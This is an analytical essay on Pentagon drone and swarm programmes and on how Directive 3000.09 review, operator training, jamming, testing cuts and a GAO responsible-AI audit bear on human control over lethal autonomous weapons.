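Most of the small drones probably don't need senior review, because a drone that attacks only what its pilot has selected is semi-autonomous. Some may fall outside Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, because it does not apply to munitions that an operator steers by wire. The Shrike 10 Fiber, which won the first Gauntlet in the Pentagon's largest drone programme, receives its pilot's commands through a fibre-optic cable. If the Pentagon classes it as a munition, the directive does not cover it, which is sensible because a person controls it throughout its flight.

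The larger drones that DAWG is testing are more likely to raise the question of senior review. An opinion article in Defense One (May 2026) describes DAWG's move from buying hardware towards swarm software, including the Hivemind program for LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone. Such software could send each drone to a target an operator has picked, which needs no senior review. Review would be needed if the software let the drones divide up whatever targets they find.

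The Pentagon doesn't usually disclose which weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders can't tell whether officials have approved a swarm, exempted it, or not yet considered it.

Hegseth's plans could still visibly conflict with the review. According to Military Times' summary of his speech, he wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises "and, when possible, combat", and then quickly expand whatever works. Under the directive, putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding, so an autonomous weapon that is not exempt must pass both reviews before its first combat test. The second review requires evidence that the weapon works, which would have to come from exercises. The deputy secretary could waive the review in an urgent case, but not the directive's testing requirements.

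Frequent software updates could also strain the review process. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, spoke of drone innovation "in terms of weeks". If engineers updated a swarm's software every three weeks (about 17 times a year), and one update in five changed its targets or missions enough to require a new review, three senior officials would have to consider the same weapon three or four times a year, along with every other weapon on their list. They could approve a range of changes in advance, such as new camouflage patterns for a type of vehicle already on the target list. They could also sign without much reading, which would be the same problem as a hurried operator approving targets, but at the top of the Pentagon.

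### Operators and training

The Pentagon has been clearer about the number of drones than about how many people will operate them. Hegseth announced new career paths for "autonomous warfighters" in September. The November memo set a 4 December deadline for Project Agincourt to direct the services on robotics career fields and ratings (the Navy's term for enlisted specialities). By then the Pentagon had been accepting Drone Dominance deliveries for about six months.

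The important ratio for human control is the number of drones in the air per operator. The total number of drones per operator is a poor measure because one-way drones are ammunition. A pilot who flies one at a time can use up ten in a day and still give each attack full attention. With today's FPV drones, the ratio in the air is usually one, since the pilot has to steer. Swarm software is meant to raise it, but if a swarm sends 100 strike requests in ten minutes and each takes 20 seconds to examine, the work needs at least four people.

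About 100 service members in the first Gauntlet received two hours of training on each system before flying the drones at targets about ten kilometres away, according to SlashGear's *30,000 New Drones*. Two hours is a fair test of whether a drone is easy to fly, and the limit probably favoured drones with simpler controls. The organisers had already chosen the targets, so the exercise did not measure how well new pilots can tell soldiers from civilians in shaky, dim video.

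The Pentagon can teach that separately, and many participants will have learned the law of war and the rules of engagement elsewhere. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026) that service members must also learn the limits of AI systems and recognise when it is wrong to leave a decision to the machine. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment supports this, because people with a moderate background in AI followed an AI's advice more readily than beginners or the best informed. A short course that teaches people to operate a swarm, but not how it fails, might leave many of them with that moderate level of knowledge.

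### Vehicles, software and tests

The budget request does not show how much of DAWG's money would go to drones and how much to controlling them. An official cited by Task & Purpose listed procurement, operations and maintenance, training, sustainment and "enabling capabilities", but gave no amount for any of them. Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026) also lists a logistics network and counter-drone systems. One per cent of the $53.6 billion would give training $536 million, which could pay for a great deal of it. A tenth of that share would be less than $54 million, for a force that plans to use hundreds of thousands of drones.

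The budget's categories don't show whether DAWG's money will go to buying drones or testing them. The request puts the money under research and development, but Whitney explained that the Pentagon can buy items with research money and that DAWG expects to keep changing designs instead of choosing one and buying it for years. A delivery of 5,000 armed drones and a year of tests on their software could therefore appear under the same heading.

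Drone Dominance's spending is easier to interpret because the program mainly buys drones. The second Gauntlet was to lead to at least $300 million in orders. Spread over 60,000 drones, that is $5,000 each, the price SlashGear reports. The Pentagon hopes eventually to pay about $2,000. Such low prices leave little room for an expensive camera or a secure radio, both of which help a pilot see what is under attack. They also make it cheaper to abandon an attack. A pilot unsure about a target can crash a $5,000 drone in a field and try again, while a commander who has launched a million-dollar missile has more reason to find a use for it.

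In 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the director of operational test and evaluation, who can order further trials after a software change. The cut leaves fewer people with no stake in the programme to examine test results, at a time when drone software has begun to change every few weeks. It won't necessarily reduce the number of tests, because the services carry out most of them themselves.

Hegseth's method of testing has some independent support. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, published a study comparing the Pentagon's testing policies with those of leading companies. The companies test repeatedly during development, involve testers early and keep collecting users' opinions. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the policies covering most of the Pentagon's weapons spending largely omitted these practices. West's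 plan to put soldiers and engineers together in short cycles answers part of that criticism, and the Gauntlets already collect operators' views.

But users and engineers who want a drone in service next month may both overlook a fault that would harm someone else, such as a tendency to mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle. The Senate committee would give the proposed command its own operational test authority, so the organisation that wants the weapons would also judge whether they are ready. Special operations forces have long had similar arrangements for their own equipment, but they buy in small numbers, whereas an unnoticed fault in a $5,000 drone could be repeated in 60,000 copies.

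### When jamming cuts the link

Jamming does more to weaken human control than any budget decision, because a pilot cannot steer or recall a drone that receives no signal. Most FPV drones use a few well-known radio bands, which military jammers can flood with noise. Ukrainian commanders told Robert Work about drones lost to Russian jamming as early as 2015. Designers have since tried to build drones that have no radio link or do not depend on one.

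The Shrike 10 Fiber resists jamming without letting the drone make any decisions. SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, developed it with the London company Skycutter. The drone unwinds up to 20 kilometres of optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and returns high-definition video, so there is no radio signal to jam or to reveal the drone. Tech Times reports that operators kept control of it under jamming that made radio-controlled competitors lose theirs, and attributes its score of 99.3 out of 100, nearly 12 points ahead of the next drone, to this. The score also covered other things, and Tech Times is a minor source for a technical claim. The design itself is better evidence that jamming is a serious problem in Ukraine, since there would be little reason to use the fibre if radio worked reliably.

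A fibre-optic cable keeps the pilot in control, but it can snag or break, and it ties each drone to one launch point. Fifty drones weaving around one another would soon tangle their fibres. A range of 20 kilometres would also be too short for the distances in the western Pacific, where Replicator's planners expected to fight. Fibre therefore suits the small drones that Drone Dominance buys for infantry much better than the long-range swarms DAWG is working on.

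If a drone uses radio and loses it, its designers must have decided beforehand what it will do next.

| Behaviour without a link | Under Directive 3000.09 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lands, returns or circles until the link comes back | Not autonomous; no senior review | The enemy stops or delays the attack by jamming |
| Flies on to a fixed point the operator chose, such as a bunker | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | The attack continues, but nobody can call it off |
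| Follows and hits a moving vehicle the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | The attack continues if the software keeps hold of the right vehicle |
| Searches for another target of the same type | Autonomous; senior review | The attack continues against something nobody selected |

The third behaviour is a compromise that needs only modest software. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, so if a jammer beside the target cuts the link one kilometre out, the pilot's decision is 36 seconds old at impact. A child could still run into the road in that time, but far less can change than in the two hours a Harpy-type munition may spend searching. This automation preserves most of the pilot's judgment and costs less than developing a drone that finds its own targets.

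The Pentagon can also keep a person in charge by buying enough cheap drones to accept some losses. If jamming defeats six drones in ten and every drone that gets through hits its target, a unit that needs ten hits must launch 25. The extra 15 cost $75,000 at current prices, which is often less than the price of a single guided missile. This approach fails if jamming stops nearly all the drones, or if each one costs $1 million and has taken hours to reach the area. In those cases commanders will want the fourth behaviour in the table.

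Ukraine's example can support either side. Hegseth concludes that "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars", but that armies need a system built to adapt, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Adaptation might mean more autonomy or longer control cables for remotely piloted drones. The first Gauntlet's result suggests that remotely piloted drones are competitive, at least at infantry ranges.

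### The GAO's ten projects

On 14 October 2026 the GAO published a study of how the Pentagon follows its own guidance on responsible AI. Congress had asked for it in a Senate report on the 2025 defence bill. The guidance, a 2021 memorandum, sets out six tenets that stress central oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR (in a report carried by KJZZ) that the department had signalled the tenets should be put into practice, but that a memorandum does not have the force of a department instruction. The tenets therefore carry less authority than Directive 3000.09.

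The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about ten selected projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The ten, out of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects, include tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. They overlap with the drone purchases, but the survey was not a study of those purchases. Officials on most of the projects had taken at least first steps towards the tenets.

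| What officials reported | Projects, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

The first figure is the least worrying, because a team that looks for risks should find some. It would be more useful to know what the other four teams had done. The second is harder to excuse, although some projects were at an early stage and their requirements may still change. The third matters most for drones whose software changes in service. Monitoring is meant to catch mismatches like the one between the Patriot's missile catalogue and the conditions of the 2003 Iraq war.

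The GAO study is better evidence that such problems exist than of how common they are, because ten projects are too few to support an estimate for the other 300. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The uncertainty is greater here because the auditors selected the projects.

The GAO's findings about the central office do not depend on a sample. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI Division in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A working council that lets different parts of the Pentagon share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division was busy writing guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told the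 GAO that closer cooperation could have eased problems they had during that gap.

The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and address its staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both, but had done neither by 22 October. Officials in the AI office, which had recently been moved to report to the under secretary for research and engineering, had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the posts during the reorganisation. Three people cannot advise 300 projects in much depth, because even if they divided the work equally and did nothing else, each would have about two days a year per project.

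Hegseth openly stated the priority behind this in a January speech at SpaceX, arguing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about some uses, such as software that sorts surveillance images for an analyst to check. But he offered no measure of either risk, and the offices that might provide one are short of staff.

### The case that there is no gap

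The Pentagon has a good answer to most of this. Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgment over the use of force, which a commander can exercise before launch without approving each shot. A person flies most of the drones ordered so far. An FPV pilot who watches the target until impact has more control over the attack than a crew that fires a homing missile it cannot recall, and few people argue that using such missiles violates the doctrine.

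The answer also covers the contracts, because the directive binds the services whether or not a solicitation repeats it. The small number of published requirements on human control could mean that officials consider the existing rules sufficient. A programme's name also proves little, since "autonomous fires" might refer to a launcher that drives itself to a firing position and waits for a crew to choose the target.

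This reasoning is convincing for Drone Dominance as it stood in 2026, but less so for swarms, because a drone can change category without looking any different. Engineers could load coordination software onto radio-controlled drones that the Pentagon bought as remotely piloted weapons, and a later version of the software might let the drones pick targets from a list. Whether that version went to senior review would depend on someone in the programme judging it a substantial change and reporting it. The testing and responsible AI offices are best placed to check that judgment from outside the programme.

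Staffing could also widen the gap, even if no one decides to loosen the rules. A battalion with 100 drones and 100 pilots can attack targets one by one. If it instead has swarm software and two trained operators for those 100 drones, it can use all the drones at once only by giving broad orders. Its commander will have to choose between giving those orders and leaving most of the drones on the ground.
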